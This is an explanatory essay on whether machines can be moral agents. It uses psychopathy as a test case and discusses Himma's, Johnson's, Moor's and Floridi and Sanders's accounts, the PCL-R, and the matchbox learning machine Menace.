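# Artificial moral agents and the test case of psychopathy

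## What moral agency, moral emotion and psychopathy mean

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be answerable for what it does. Ordinary adults are moral agents, but newborn babies, cats and thermostats are not. An artificial moral agent would be a manufactured system that meets this definition. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether one is possible. Much of the disagreement is about whether a moral agent must have feelings. Some hold that a machine could qualify without ever feeling guilt or pity, while others hold that a machine without feelings could talk about right and wrong but would not be a moral agent.

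Psychopaths matter to this dispute because they seem to be human beings in a position close to the machine's. Psychopathy is a personality construct marked by shallow emotion, callousness and lack of remorse, often with impulsive and antisocial conduct. Psychopaths can state the rules, plan and choose, and they are under no delusion about what they are doing, but they feel no remorse when they hurt someone. If they are still moral agents, a machine's lack of remorse cannot by itself exclude it from moral agency. If they are not, then neither are many people whom courts now punish and whom their victims blame.

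Journalists have compared AI systems to psychopaths for years. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, collects their headlines, including one from 2018 about "Norman", supposedly the world's first psychopath AI. She takes the analogy seriously but limits it. A psychopath is a conscious human being who could in principle feel guilt but pathologically does not, whereas an AI system feels no guilt because, as far as anyone can show, it feels nothing.

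### Agents, patients and responsibility

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong because its interests matter morally for their own sake. A dog is a moral patient, since kicking it wrongs the dog and not only its owner. But a dog is not a moral agent, since it does nothing morally wrong when it steals food. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) likewise distinguishes agents, who can do wrong, from patients, who can be wronged, and describes machine ethics as raising both questions about computers and robots. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose 2004 paper is a much-cited defence of machine moral agency, complained that ethicists had studied at length who counts as a patient but neglected who counts as an agent, as *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) recounts.

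Moral responsibility is what makes it fitting to praise or blame someone. If a friend promises to feed your cat and forgets, you can fairly blame her, but not if a snowstorm shut the roads. Whether she is to blame for this lapse depends first on whether she is the kind of being who can be to blame for anything. Nerantzi calls that general standing "moral-agent-capacity responsibility". Small children lack it, and the argument over psychopaths is about whether they lack it too.

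Writers use "moral agent" for at least four things, and the four can come apart:

- **Having duties.** A company has a duty not to sell spoiled food, whether or not there is any sense in which a company cares who falls ill.
- **Acting for moral reasons.** A four-year-old who gives her crying brother half a biscuit, because he is crying, acts for a moral reason. Nobody would hold her fully to account if she had kept it.
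- **Being open to blame.** Courts treat a psychopathic swindler as blameworthy, though it is doubtful that he ever acts for a moral reason.
- **Causing moral good or evil.** A faulty hospital pump can kill a patient, and no one thinks the pump did wrong.

The definition at the start of this section combines the second and third of these uses. Floridi and Sanders use something closer to the last, plus conditions on how the system operates, and accept what they call "mind-less morality". The philosopher Kenneth Himma, by contrast, requires consciousness and intentionality (having states that are about something). According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, Himma was trying to give a general definition of moral agency, whereas Floridi and Sanders proposed to change the current one. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree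 about whether to call it a moral agent. They would be disagreeing only about a word, but whether anything without feelings can act for a moral reason is a substantive question.

### Feeling and empathy

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of a stubbed toe. A being could conceivably be conscious without being sentient, because some experiences, such as looking at a grey wall, need not be pleasant or unpleasant.

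Moral emotions are emotions tied to the interests of others or to one's own wrongdoing, such as guilt after reading a friend's diary. Following psychologists, Nerantzi uses the term more broadly to include admiration for good deeds and anger or disgust at bad ones. Clinicians report a narrower deficit in psychopaths, mainly of guilt, remorse and compassion, and a person without remorse may still feel plenty of anger.

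An emotion involves more than a feeling. When a hiker meets a bear, he judges it dangerous, his heart speeds up, he has an unpleasant feeling, his jaw drops, he wants to run, and his attention narrows to the bear. An engineer could build a robot that classifies the bear as dangerous, ignores the scenery and rolls away. The robot would lack the unpleasant feeling, and the dispute about artificial moral agents is largely about whether morality requires such feelings.

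Empathy divides in a similar way. Cognitive empathy is the ability to represent what another person thinks or feels. A host uses it when he sees a guest glance at the door and works out that she wants to leave. Affective empathy is sharing, to some degree, what the other person feels. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, gives the example of feeling compassion for a friend who is in tears because her dog has died. The feeling has to suit the friend's situation but need not match her grief exactly. Bollard counts both catching another person's distress and feeling concern for that person as affective empathy. A confidence trickster who detects a widow's loneliness and uses it to empty her bank account has plenty of cognitive empathy but, it seems, no affective empathy.

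### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The most widely used classification of machines in this debate comes from the philosopher James Moor. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he ranks ethical agents by how much ethics is in the agent itself.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. One example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's example is the cash machine, which must pay out the right sum and checks that funds are available. Vice can be built in too, as when a virus makes a computer send spam.

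An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in varied situations, work out what to do and resolve conflicts between principles. Moor thinks of such an agent as acting *from* ethics, not merely in accordance with it. His only examples in 2009 were fictional robots like Isaac Asimov's, which consult three laws before they act. Chatbots will now argue through a moral dilemma on request, but it is debatable whether they fit the description. A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's example is the normal adult human being, and he names no machine that qualifies.

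In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the paper, Moor (2007) allowed that one agent may be of several kinds at once, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

The step from explicit to full moral agency is what matters for psychopaths. Moor recommends that roboticists aim for explicit agents rather than full ones, and he proposes judging a robot's competence mainly by the justifications it gives. If these are as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, the robot is competent in that area. He adds that a robot with no emotions might manage with a theory of human needs and a list of behavioural signs to watch for, which amounts to cognitive empathy by inference. This is a sensible standard of competence, but a fluent psychopath could meet it, because he too can produce good justifications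 and read the signs. The doubt about him is whether he cares about any of it. Moor does not claim that such a robot would be answerable for its acts; he would have its owners repair it.

### Psychopathy as clinicians use the term

The modern description of psychopathy begins with the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). According to Ramirez in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, Cleckley's patients had been in and out of prisons and hospitals for cheque fraud, bigamy, theft and assault, and most were not murderers. He listed sixteen traits, including superficial charm, untruthfulness and absence of remorse. He wrote that words like "goodness" and "evil" did not move one patient, "Frank", as though he were colour-blind to that side of life. Frank could repeat the words but could not realise that he didn't understand them. *Psychopathic Personality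 Traits Scale (PPTS)* lists the favourable features in Cleckley's portrait as resilience to anxiety, absence of irrational thinking and rarity of suicide. The portrait also included rule-breaking, but not as a central feature.

Most research on offenders now uses the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. A rater interviews the subject, reads his institutional file and scores twenty items as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (clearly present), for a total between 0 and 40. Ramirez gives typical scores of 5 or 6 for people in general and 12 to 18 for prisoners. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30, but *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity* notes that 25 has been suggested for Europe, and researchers who have only the file also tend to use 25.

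Eighteen of the items fall under two broad factors, which *Rational, emotional, or both?* sets out:

| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1: emotional-interpersonal | Interpersonal | superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation |
| 1: emotional-interpersonal | Affective | lack of remorse or guilt, shallow affect, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility |
| 2: antisocial | Lifestyle | proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, parasitic lifestyle, lack of realistic long-term goals |
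| 2: antisocial | Antisocial | poor behavioural control, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, revocation of conditional release, criminal versatility |

The other two items, promiscuity and a string of short marriages, count towards the total only.

Philosophers usually pay too little attention to how the PCL-R is scored. The four affective items contribute at most 8 points, and the other sixteen contribute up to 32. In principle, someone could reach the cut-off of 30 while scoring zero for both lack of remorse and lack of empathy, though this is presumably rare because the two factors correlate. It is easier to imagine someone with the maximum on all eight Factor 1 items and zero on the rest, who would score 16, well below any cut-off in use. A high PCL-R score is therefore good evidence that someone lacks moral emotions, but it is possible to score high without lacking them, and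 a low score does not show that they are present.

Estimates of how many prisoners are psychopaths vary widely. Ramirez reports that 15 to 38 per cent of male prisoners score 25 or more. *Psychopathy to Altruism* gives 16 per cent of male prisoners in the United States, and about 8 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women in England and Wales. These figures are all far below the roughly 80 per cent of prisoners who meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based mainly on a record of bad conduct. The edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual that Ramirez discusses had no separate entry for psychopathy and treated it as equivalent to antisocial personality disorder, but he argues that the two are distinct.

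*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* cites statistical studies finding that psychopathic traits differ from normal ones in degree, not in kind, so the cut-off for psychopathy does not mark a natural boundary. "The psychopath" of philosophical argument, who feels no guilt at all, is an idealised version of someone at the top of the scale.

Some people with these traits stay out of prison and do well. Writers call them "successful" or "subclinical" psychopaths, often interchangeably, but the definitions differ. For Ramirez, a successful psychopath meets the diagnostic criteria and avoids prison. For Nerantzi, a subclinical psychopath scores as high on Factor 1 as a clinical psychopath but is only mildly elevated on Factor 2. Such a person is cold and manipulative but steady enough to pursue a long plan. Nerantzi compares AI agents with this subclinical type, which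 makes sense because a system built to pursue goals efficiently has little in common with someone who cannot hold a job. The drawback is that most research has studied criminals. The psychologists Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke object that the PCL-R itself, which was developed through work in prisons, ties psychopathy too closely to crime.

### Moral and conventional rules

The moral/conventional distinction separates acts that are wrong because they harm or wrong someone from acts that are wrong only because a rule or authority forbids them. For example, a pupil who talks in class without raising her hand and a pupil who hits a classmate to make her cry both break a school rule. If the teacher allowed talking, most people would say that it was no longer wrong, but they would still say that hitting was wrong even if the teacher allowed it. People typically regard moral violations as more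 serious than conventional ones, as wrong in other times and places too, and as wrong because of what happens to the victim.

The distinction comes from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces the philosophical interest in it to their work. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had earlier thought that young children confuse the two kinds of rule, but Turiel disputed this. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish the two, and the distinction has figured in arguments about their responsibility ever since. Someone for whom "wrong" means only "not allowed" may know every rule and still not understand why hitting is worse than talking, and a machine with only a list of forbidden actions would not understand it either.

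### What makes something a test case

Accounts of moral agency usually list conditions, such as free choice, deliberation, an understanding of right and wrong, and perhaps the capacity for moral emotion. Ordinary adults meet all of them and stones meet none, so comparing the two doesn't reveal which conditions moral agency requires. A test case is a being that has some of the conditions and lacks others. If it is a moral agent despite lacking a condition, that condition is not necessary. A list leaves out something necessary if a being can meet every condition on it without being a moral agent. Bollard describes psychopaths as a test case for the hypothesis that moral agency requires empathy.

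A good test case lacks only one capacity, but prisoners with a high total score on the PCL-R typically have traits from both of its factors, feeling little guilt and also acting on impulse and planning badly. If they are not moral agents, the reason may be their poor self-control rather than their emotions. Subclinical psychopaths are a cleaner test case, though researchers know less about them. Another remedy is to compare psychopaths with a second group, as the philosopher Jeanette Kennett did with autistic people, who also have difficulties with empathy but are not amoral.

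The test also requires judging whether psychopaths are moral agents without relying on the theory being tested. A philosopher who defines moral agency by the capacity for guilt will say that psychopaths are not moral agents, and one who defines it by rational choice will say that they are, but these answers follow from the definitions and so cannot test them. How courts treat psychopaths is more independent evidence, though courts have other reasons to convict dangerous people, such as protecting the public.

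Even a clear answer on whether psychopaths are moral agents would apply only partly to machines. Psychopaths lack guilt, but they are conscious and can suffer, and there is no good evidence that any current machine is conscious or can suffer. Finding that psychopaths are moral agents would remove the objection that machines lack guilt, but not the objection that they lack consciousness.

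## The standard account of moral agency and why machines seem to fail it

On the standard account, a moral agent needs certain inner capacities, such as free choice, deliberation and an understanding of right and wrong. Defenders usually think these capacities involve consciousness. In 2009 Himma applied the account to computers. He presented it as what philosophers already mean by "moral agent", citing standard philosophy encyclopedias, and concluded that a machine could be a moral agent only if it were conscious.

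### Himma's conditions

Himma first defines an agent as a being that can perform acts. Dogs and people can, but a tree cannot, because growing leaves is something that happens to it, not something it does on purpose. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, illustrates Himma's distinction with a woman eating a sandwich. Eating is an act, since she decides to eat and her decision is about the sandwich, but her stomach then digests it without any decision on her part. An intentional state like this decision makes eating an act, and a cat can have such a state without being able to talk.

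Himma defines an artificial agent as an agent that other agents have manufactured from materials outside their own bodies. The clause about materials is presumably meant to exclude children, whom parents also make. This definition does not rule out computers.

A moral agent is accountable under moral standards for what it does. Himma holds that two capacities are each necessary for this and together sufficient. One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which includes the ability to deliberate. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, he does not freely choose what he does next.

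The other capacity is knowing right from wrong, which Himma breaks down into four abilities. A moral agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it. It must notice the facts that make a rule relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head. And it must apply rules correctly to clear cases, such as by recognizing that the rule against murder forbids setting a person on fire.

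Neither capacity mentions consciousness. Himma argues that both presuppose it, and he adds a separate argument about praise and blame. His reasoning comes to five premises:

1. Only an agent can be a moral agent, and an agent must have mental states that are about something.
2. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely, which includes being able to deliberate.
3. A moral agent must know right from wrong.
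4. A being without consciousness could not have the mental states, make the choices or possess the knowledge that premises 1 to 3 require.
5. Praise, blame, reward and punishment make sense only for a being that can have conscious states such as pride and shame.

The first four premises together imply that a moral agent must be conscious. Premise 5 implies the same conclusion on its own, because a moral agent is by definition accountable. An opponent of this conclusion therefore has to reject both premises 4 and 5.

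### Testing the premises

**Premise 1, that agents need mental states about something**, is plausible but excludes fewer machines than it seems to. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees that moral agents need intentional states but thinks many artificial systems already have them. He argues by analogy with groups. An airline can intend to open a route to Lisbon because of how its plans, budgets and decisions fit together, not because it experiences anything. If a state is intentional because it plays the right role, a machine can have intentional states too. Tollon goes further and suggests that a bee pollinating a flower is an agent, whatever it experiences, because it brings about an effect. That criterion is too broad, because it would also make the wind an agent when it pollinates flowers.

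Premise 2, on free choice, depends on what Himma means by "free". He requires at least that a being be the direct cause of its own behaviour. A chess program and the drugged man both arguably meet that standard, since the program's own calculations produce its move and the man's own rage moves his fist. But the man cannot hold back, so the example is about control, and a system could have some control over its behaviour without feeling anything. Deliberation raises a similar problem. If a chess program deliberates when it compares thousands of continuations before moving, then machines deliberate. If only conscious weighing of reasons counts, premise 2 already contains premise 4 and cannot be used to support it.

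**Premise 3, that a moral agent must know right from wrong**, has few opponents, but there is disagreement about what counts as knowing. A chatbot will reliably answer that it is wrong to set fire to a person, and it will pick out the loaded gun as the morally important detail in a story. If the four abilities only require sorting cases correctly, machines have at least a good part of them. Anyone who thinks they require a richer kind of understanding has to explain what that adds.

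The argument depends most on **premise 4, that these capacities presuppose consciousness**, and Himma claims only that it is reasonable. As Tollon reconstructs the argument, an agent has to grasp its reasons from the inside, or they would be arbitrary and not really reasons. But a chess program's move need not be arbitrary. It moves the bishop to protect the queen, and if the queen were safe it would move something else. The premise is more convincing for moral knowledge. Someone who had never felt pain could learn that burning people is forbidden and still not understand what is so bad about being burned. The philosopher Carissa Véliz has since developed an argument of this kind based on sentience.

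Gudmunsen gives another argument against premise 4, which he calls the Epistemic Challenge. He argues that people judge competently who is a moral agent without knowing which other beings are conscious, so consciousness cannot be one of the conditions they apply. He considers the replies that we do know other people are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are hard to check. To meet them, he restricts the challenge to non-humans, because it is uncertain whether they are conscious and the question may have no determinate answer.

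The restriction deals with the first reply better than with the second. Jurors cannot observe an intention to kill, but murder still requires one. The competent judgements we make about non-humans are nearly all negative. We can tell that a dog is not a moral agent without knowing what it experiences, because it lacks moral knowledge. That leaves open whether a being with moral knowledge would also have to be conscious to be a moral agent. Still, The Epistemic Challenge shows that Himma's consciousness condition would be very hard to apply to a machine that met all the others.

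**Premise 5, on praise and blame**, is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on a theory of how minds work. It seems pointless to punish something that cannot mind being punished. Robert Sparrow has argued similarly that robots are hard to hold responsible because they cannot suffer. Tollon replies that an agent can be responsible whether or not anyone can punish it. He has a point, because blame does more than inflict discomfort. A customer who complains that a bank cheated her wants an admission, an explanation and a change in how the bank behaves, and she can want all this without supposing that the bank has feelings. A defender of Himma will answer that her complaint is addressed to the people who run the bank. Premise 5 is strong if blame is meant to make a wrongdoer feel bad, but much weaker if it is meant to demand an answer.

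### Whether the conditions include moral emotion

Himma's conditions for moral agency do not include guilt, remorse or compassion. His example of someone who fails to know right from wrong is a person with a psychotic condition who cannot understand the moral character of her behaviour. Her case differs from that of someone who understands what they are doing but feels nothing about it.

The argument could still implicitly require moral emotion in two places. The more obvious is premise 5, because shame is at least close to guilt. If Himma means that a moral agent must be capable of shame in particular, he makes something like a moral emotion a condition of accountability. If pride and shame are only examples, the capacity for any pleasant or unpleasant experience would be enough, and a man who felt no shame but hated prison would meet the condition. The second reading fits better with what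 Himma wrote in 2007, when he tied punishment to the possibility of producing an unpleasant mental state.

The other place is the phrase "minimally adequate understanding" of moral concepts. Some philosophers think nobody understands "wrong" without the feelings that go with it. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, describe Raffaele Rodogno's argument that grasping morality takes both feelings and a sense of when those feelings are appropriate. On his view, a person who had never felt guilt could repeat the word "wrong", as Cleckley's patient Frank did, without fully understanding it. Himma's examples don't support this, because a gun at someone's head and a person on fire are such plain cases that one can classify them without any feeling. A harder case, such as noticing that a joke at a funeral has humiliated the widow, might take empathy, but cognitive empathy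 could be enough.

As written, the standard account requires consciousness but not moral emotion. Psychopathy can test the account only on this reading. If "knowing right from wrong" included the capacity for remorse, someone without remorse would fail the account's conditions, and their case could not show that the conditions leave anything out.

### Johnson's argument that computers are moral entities

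Himma leaves the door open to a conscious machine. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, closes it. She takes five conditions for action from contemporary philosophy:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, as when it moves its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
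4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient.

Computers meet the last four conditions without much difficulty. A computer's internal states can cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine, and a patient can die as a result. Johnson argues that computers fail the first condition because they don't have mental states. She adds that even if we called some of their states mental, computers would still lack the intending to act, which comes from an agent's freedom.

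In Johnson's example, two men, John and Jack, have identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both think she is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun within reach. John picks it up and fires, but Jack does not. John formed an intending to act and Jack didn't, a difference Johnson attributes to their freedom.

She considers the reply that some computers, such as neural networks, are also non-deterministic and so perhaps free. She answers that we have no way of knowing whether this non-determinism resembles human freedom in the way that matters. That is a fair reason to doubt that computers are free, but it does not establish her conclusion that they can never be independent moral agents.

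Johnson still thinks computers are moral entities, not morally neutral objects, even though they are not moral agents. Unlike a stone, which is shaped by natural forces, a computer is designed to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs, and it remains ready to do so. She calls this the computer's intentionality, and she traces it to the designer who built it in and the user who triggers it. When a person acts with a computer, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute to the action.

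Johnson illustrates this with a landmine that explodes under a child years after a war. Nobody else is nearby, and neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions still explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns which methods work best. Its designer may no longer know how it works. Johnson thinks this makes no difference, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn", and people who release software they cannot predict must answer for the risk. She therefore rejects any description of a machine that leaves out the people around it, and so disagrees with Floridi and Sanders.

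Johnson is right that complexity does not excuse designers and users, but this doesn't rule out the machine being an agent too. A general who orders a massacre acts together with the soldiers who carry it out. He is to blame, and his intentions explain why they are in the village with rifles. Yet each soldier is still a moral agent and may also be to blame. To exclude the machine, Johnson has to rely on her claim that it lacks mental states and freedom.

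### Whether human beings meet the standard

People may not have the freedom Johnson requires. If nothing in John's beliefs, desires or character explains why he fired and Jack did not, the difference looks like luck, which is a strange basis for blame. If something does explain it, John's act may have been determined. Johnson concedes that this part of human agency is "somewhat mysterious" but thinks morality makes no sense without it. Many philosophers disagree, including compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do, as long as they act on their own values or respond to reasons. Gudmunsen, a compatibilist, observes that Johnson's position is unusual in machine ethics.

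Tollon makes a similar but broader objection, that the standard account relies on metaphysical assumptions that do not hold even for human agents. His main evidence is what philosophers call skilled coping. An experienced driver changes gear, checks the mirror and slows for a bend without thinking about it. If an act requires a conscious mental state, he argues, then driving is not an act, which is absurd. He adds that we can never inspect another person's experiences. We credit people with beliefs and desires because doing so helps us predict what they will do, and the same method works on machines.

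The example of the driver counts against a crude version of the account, on which a conscious decision precedes every act. Himma requires only capacities, which the driver still has. He is awake, he can say why he braked, and he can start paying attention if a child runs into the road. A sleepwalker who drove the same route would be a better counterexample, but most people would hesitate to call the driving his own act, and even more to blame him for it. Tollon also calls the standard account "Carbonist" because in practice it restricts agency to carbon-based creatures. He admits that it does not strictly require this, and Himma's conclusion concerns consciousness rather than carbon.

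The charge is therefore much more damaging to Johnson than to Himma. Her condition may exclude everyone, but his requires only consciousness, which ordinary people plainly have.

### The objection from design

Suppose that engineers build a robot with everything the standard account demands, including consciousness. Somebody would still have given it its character. Susan Wolf imagined an android in this position. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* recounts her conclusion that, given how it was programmed, we could consistently take only an "objective attitude" towards it. We could manage or repair it, but resentment and gratitude would be out of place.

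Hakli and Mäkelä turn this thought into an argument. They note that critics of robot responsibility usually name some capacity that robots lack, and that roboticists then promise to build it into the next model. So they grant the roboticists every capacity, emotions included, and argue that the robot might still not be responsible because of how it acquired them. They also distinguish two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can perceive, learn and act without an operator. Moral responsibility requires autonomy in a stronger sense, roughly the capacity to govern oneself by one's own values.

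Their key example comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase her values and install Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. The two women are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect, but Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

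Unlike Beth, a robot has no earlier values for anyone to erase. Mele deals with this kind of case by imagining a devil who creates an agent with built-in values that it cannot shed. Mele counts these values as compelled even though the devil overrode nothing. Hakli and Mäkelä say that robots are like this agent. Even a robot that learns needs an initial goal, such as a reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training. Engineers choose the formula and the robot cannot shed it, so they conclude that the robot is not responsible for actions rooted in it. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä extend the argument and deny that robots could be even partly responsible as members of a team with humans.

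The natural reply is that genes and upbringing program people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows sick of killing and ends up a peace activist. But they also accept that compelled values need not come from another agent, which weakens their argument considerably. Every baby is born with a dislike of pain and a desire for food and company. Nobody chose these values, and few people could get rid of them. If having such values destroys autonomy, then people aren't autonomous either. If people are autonomous because they can revise so many of their other values, then a robot that could revise its values as thoroughly as the mercenary did would be autonomous too, whatever values its engineers gave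 it.

Gudmunsen reaches a similar conclusion by asking what design is. He proposes that to design something is to intentionally create or modify a material so that the resulting system has a function, and that this function must explain a good part of how the system behaves. Parents who had a single gene edited to protect their child from cancer would not have designed the child, since resistance to cancer explains hardly anything the child does. Dogs, after centuries of selective breeding, are a borderline case. Every artificial system, including one that learns, counts as designed.

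Whether design removes autonomy then depends on one's theory of responsibility. In some theories, only the agent's present state matters. In Harry Frankfurt's, for example, what matters is whether a person's desires fit with her higher-order desires, her desires about what to want. A defender of such a theory can accept that Beth is now autonomous and that a suitably built robot would be too. Someone who thinks history matters can hold that Beth's history disqualifies her without holding the same of every designed agent. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories, though some theories make building one much harder than others do.

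He is less hopeful about machines built in the usual way. In his thesis, he argues that an artificial system could respond well to moral reasons, but many such systems would do so by deferring to human moral judgement, and so would not be responsible for the result. He suggests letting artificial agents evolve in simulated environments, so that no engineer picks their values.

Training is somewhere between programming and upbringing. Developers adjust a chatbot over many rounds until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its responses line by line. If they use a reward function, it shapes the system without necessarily becoming something the system wants. Parents also reward and correct, but a child can argue back, compare her parents with other people and eventually leave home. Developers can retrain a finished system whenever they dislike its conclusions. Hakli and Mäkelä thought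 that robots differ from committees and companies because a group always remains under its members' control, while a robot at some point starts to act without its makers. A system that its developers can retrain at will is more like the group, and this continuing control is a better reason to doubt its autonomy than the fact that somebody made it.

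## Moral agency defined by interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

On a functionalist account, moral agency depends on what a system does and how its states are organised, not on whether it has feelings. The best-known version is Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They claim that a system can be a moral agent, in the looser sense of a source of moral good or evil, without free will or mental states, and they do not claim that machines have either.

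The proposal grew out of a problem about classifying harms. *Artificial Evil*, an earlier paper by Floridi and Sanders, starts from the traditional division between moral evil, which people cause (such as war and torture), and natural evil, which they don't (such as earthquakes and floods). Harm done by software that runs on its own fits neither category well. If a spam filter learns to delete job offers, nobody intended the harm, but it didn't have a natural cause either.

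### Levels of abstraction

People have never agreed on a definition of "agent". Floridi and Sanders think this is because the usual definitions leave out the point of view from which they apply. They take Alan Turing as their model. He fixed a setting, a typed conversation, and asked what a machine would have to do there to count as intelligent, rather than defining intelligence.

They illustrate points of view with an overheard conversation about an unnamed object. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers with engines, says its engine is not the original and its leather is worn. Carole, an economist, says its market value is stable but its spare parts are expensive. All three are probably talking about a car, and they are attending to different features of it without disagreeing.

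An *observable* is a variable with a stated range of possible values and a stated feature of the system that it represents. Anne's "number of owners" is an example. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A buyer who wanted to know everything Anne and Ben know would use a larger set than either. Her level would be lower (more concrete) and theirs higher (more abstract), because theirs leave more out.

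At any moment, the values of the observables make up the system's *state* at that level. Mathematically, the system is a non-empty set of states and a family of *transitions*, each of which relates a state to one or more possible next states. A transition is external if it involves input from or output to the environment, and internal otherwise. The level of abstraction affects which transitions count as internal. An observer who records a car's speed, but not the accelerator pedal or the fuel, sees the car speed up by itself, while an observer who also records the pedal sees the car respond to the driver's foot.

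### The three criteria

At a very abstract level, a human being called Jan is an agent simply because Jan has effects on the environment. So does an earthquake, and Floridi and Sanders do not want earthquakes to be agents. They therefore move to a less abstract level, with observables for three properties:

- *Interactivity*: the system and its environment can act on each other, so that the system changes state in response to a stimulus.
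- *Autonomy*: the system can also change state without a stimulus, by an internal transition.
- *Adaptability*: the system's interactions can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

Someone who watches a rock through a video camera for thirty seconds would not count it as interactive, autonomous or adaptable, but someone who watched for centuries would see it erode and count it as interactive. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) gives other examples of Floridi's, including a pendulum, which is only autonomous, and a program that screens job applications, which appears to have all three properties. Autonomy in this sense is much weaker than what Hakli and Mäkelä meant by the word, which was governing oneself by one's own values.

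The difference between changing state and changing a rule is harder to see. A vending machine that runs out of crisps has changed state. If it also detected that crisps sell out on Fridays and began to charge more for them that day, it would have changed one of its rules.

### A matchbox machine at two levels

The paper's main worked example is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Menace plays O and has about 300 matchboxes, one for each position that could arise on its turn, counting symmetrical positions as one. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for the legal moves. An operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes the move it stands for.

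After the game, the operator adjusts the boxes that Menace used. If Menace lost, he removes a bead for each move it made. If it drew, he doubles the beads for those moves, and if it won, he quadruples them. Suppose the box for the empty board starts with one bead each for opening in the centre, a corner and a side. The chance of opening in the centre is then 1 in 3. If Menace opens there and wins, four of the six beads in the box are now centre beads, so the chance rises to 2 in 3. If it opens there and loses, the operator removes the only centre bead, and Menace never opens there again. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

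Menace is an agent at the level of an observer who watches a long series of games but cannot see the boxes. It is interactive because it responds to its opponent's moves, and autonomous because the opponent's move does not determine which available square it chooses. It is adaptable because the observer can show statistically that its way of choosing changes over many games.

A second observer sees the same games and can also look into the boxes and read the operator's manual. For this observer, the number of beads in each box is part of Menace's state. The rule is to draw a bead at random from the right box and adjust the beads after the game, and it stays the same from game to game. The first observer took a change in the number of beads for a change of rule. Menace is still interactive and autonomous, but it is not adaptable, so at this level it is not an agent.

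Floridi and Sanders think that the first level suits most modern software, because users cannot read the code, and the second suits software whose code is open. The same email filter could therefore be an agent for the customer who bought it but not for the engineer who wrote it. Something similar may be true of people, which would make this less absurd than it sounds. Anyone who could observe every connection in Jan's brain might find that Jan's learning, too, was a change of state under fixed laws. If Menace is not an agent for someone who looks into its boxes, then someone who can see inside Jan's brain should not count Jan as an agent either.

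### From agents to moral agents

The paper's term for an action that could do moral good or harm is "morally qualifiable". Any agent that can perform such an action counts as a moral agent, and no other agent does. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions.

To apply these three criteria, Floridi and Sanders imagine a security camera in a hospital. It shows two agents, H and W, who record a patient's condition, make flexible decisions about treatment and revise their procedures based on what worked before. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is a machine. They argue that if you cannot tell which is which, you should agree that both are moral agents.

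This argument resembles Turing's imitation game, except that the judge watches silent footage instead of asking questions, and it is less persuasive than the original. On camera, a nurse who poisons a patient would look the same as a nurse who confuses two bottles, but nobody concludes that the two are morally alike. Two things may be indistinguishable at a given level of abstraction only because that level leaves out what distinguishes them. Floridi and Sanders could accept this about the nurses, since they see the difference between poisoning and confusion as a matter of responsibility, which they treat separately.

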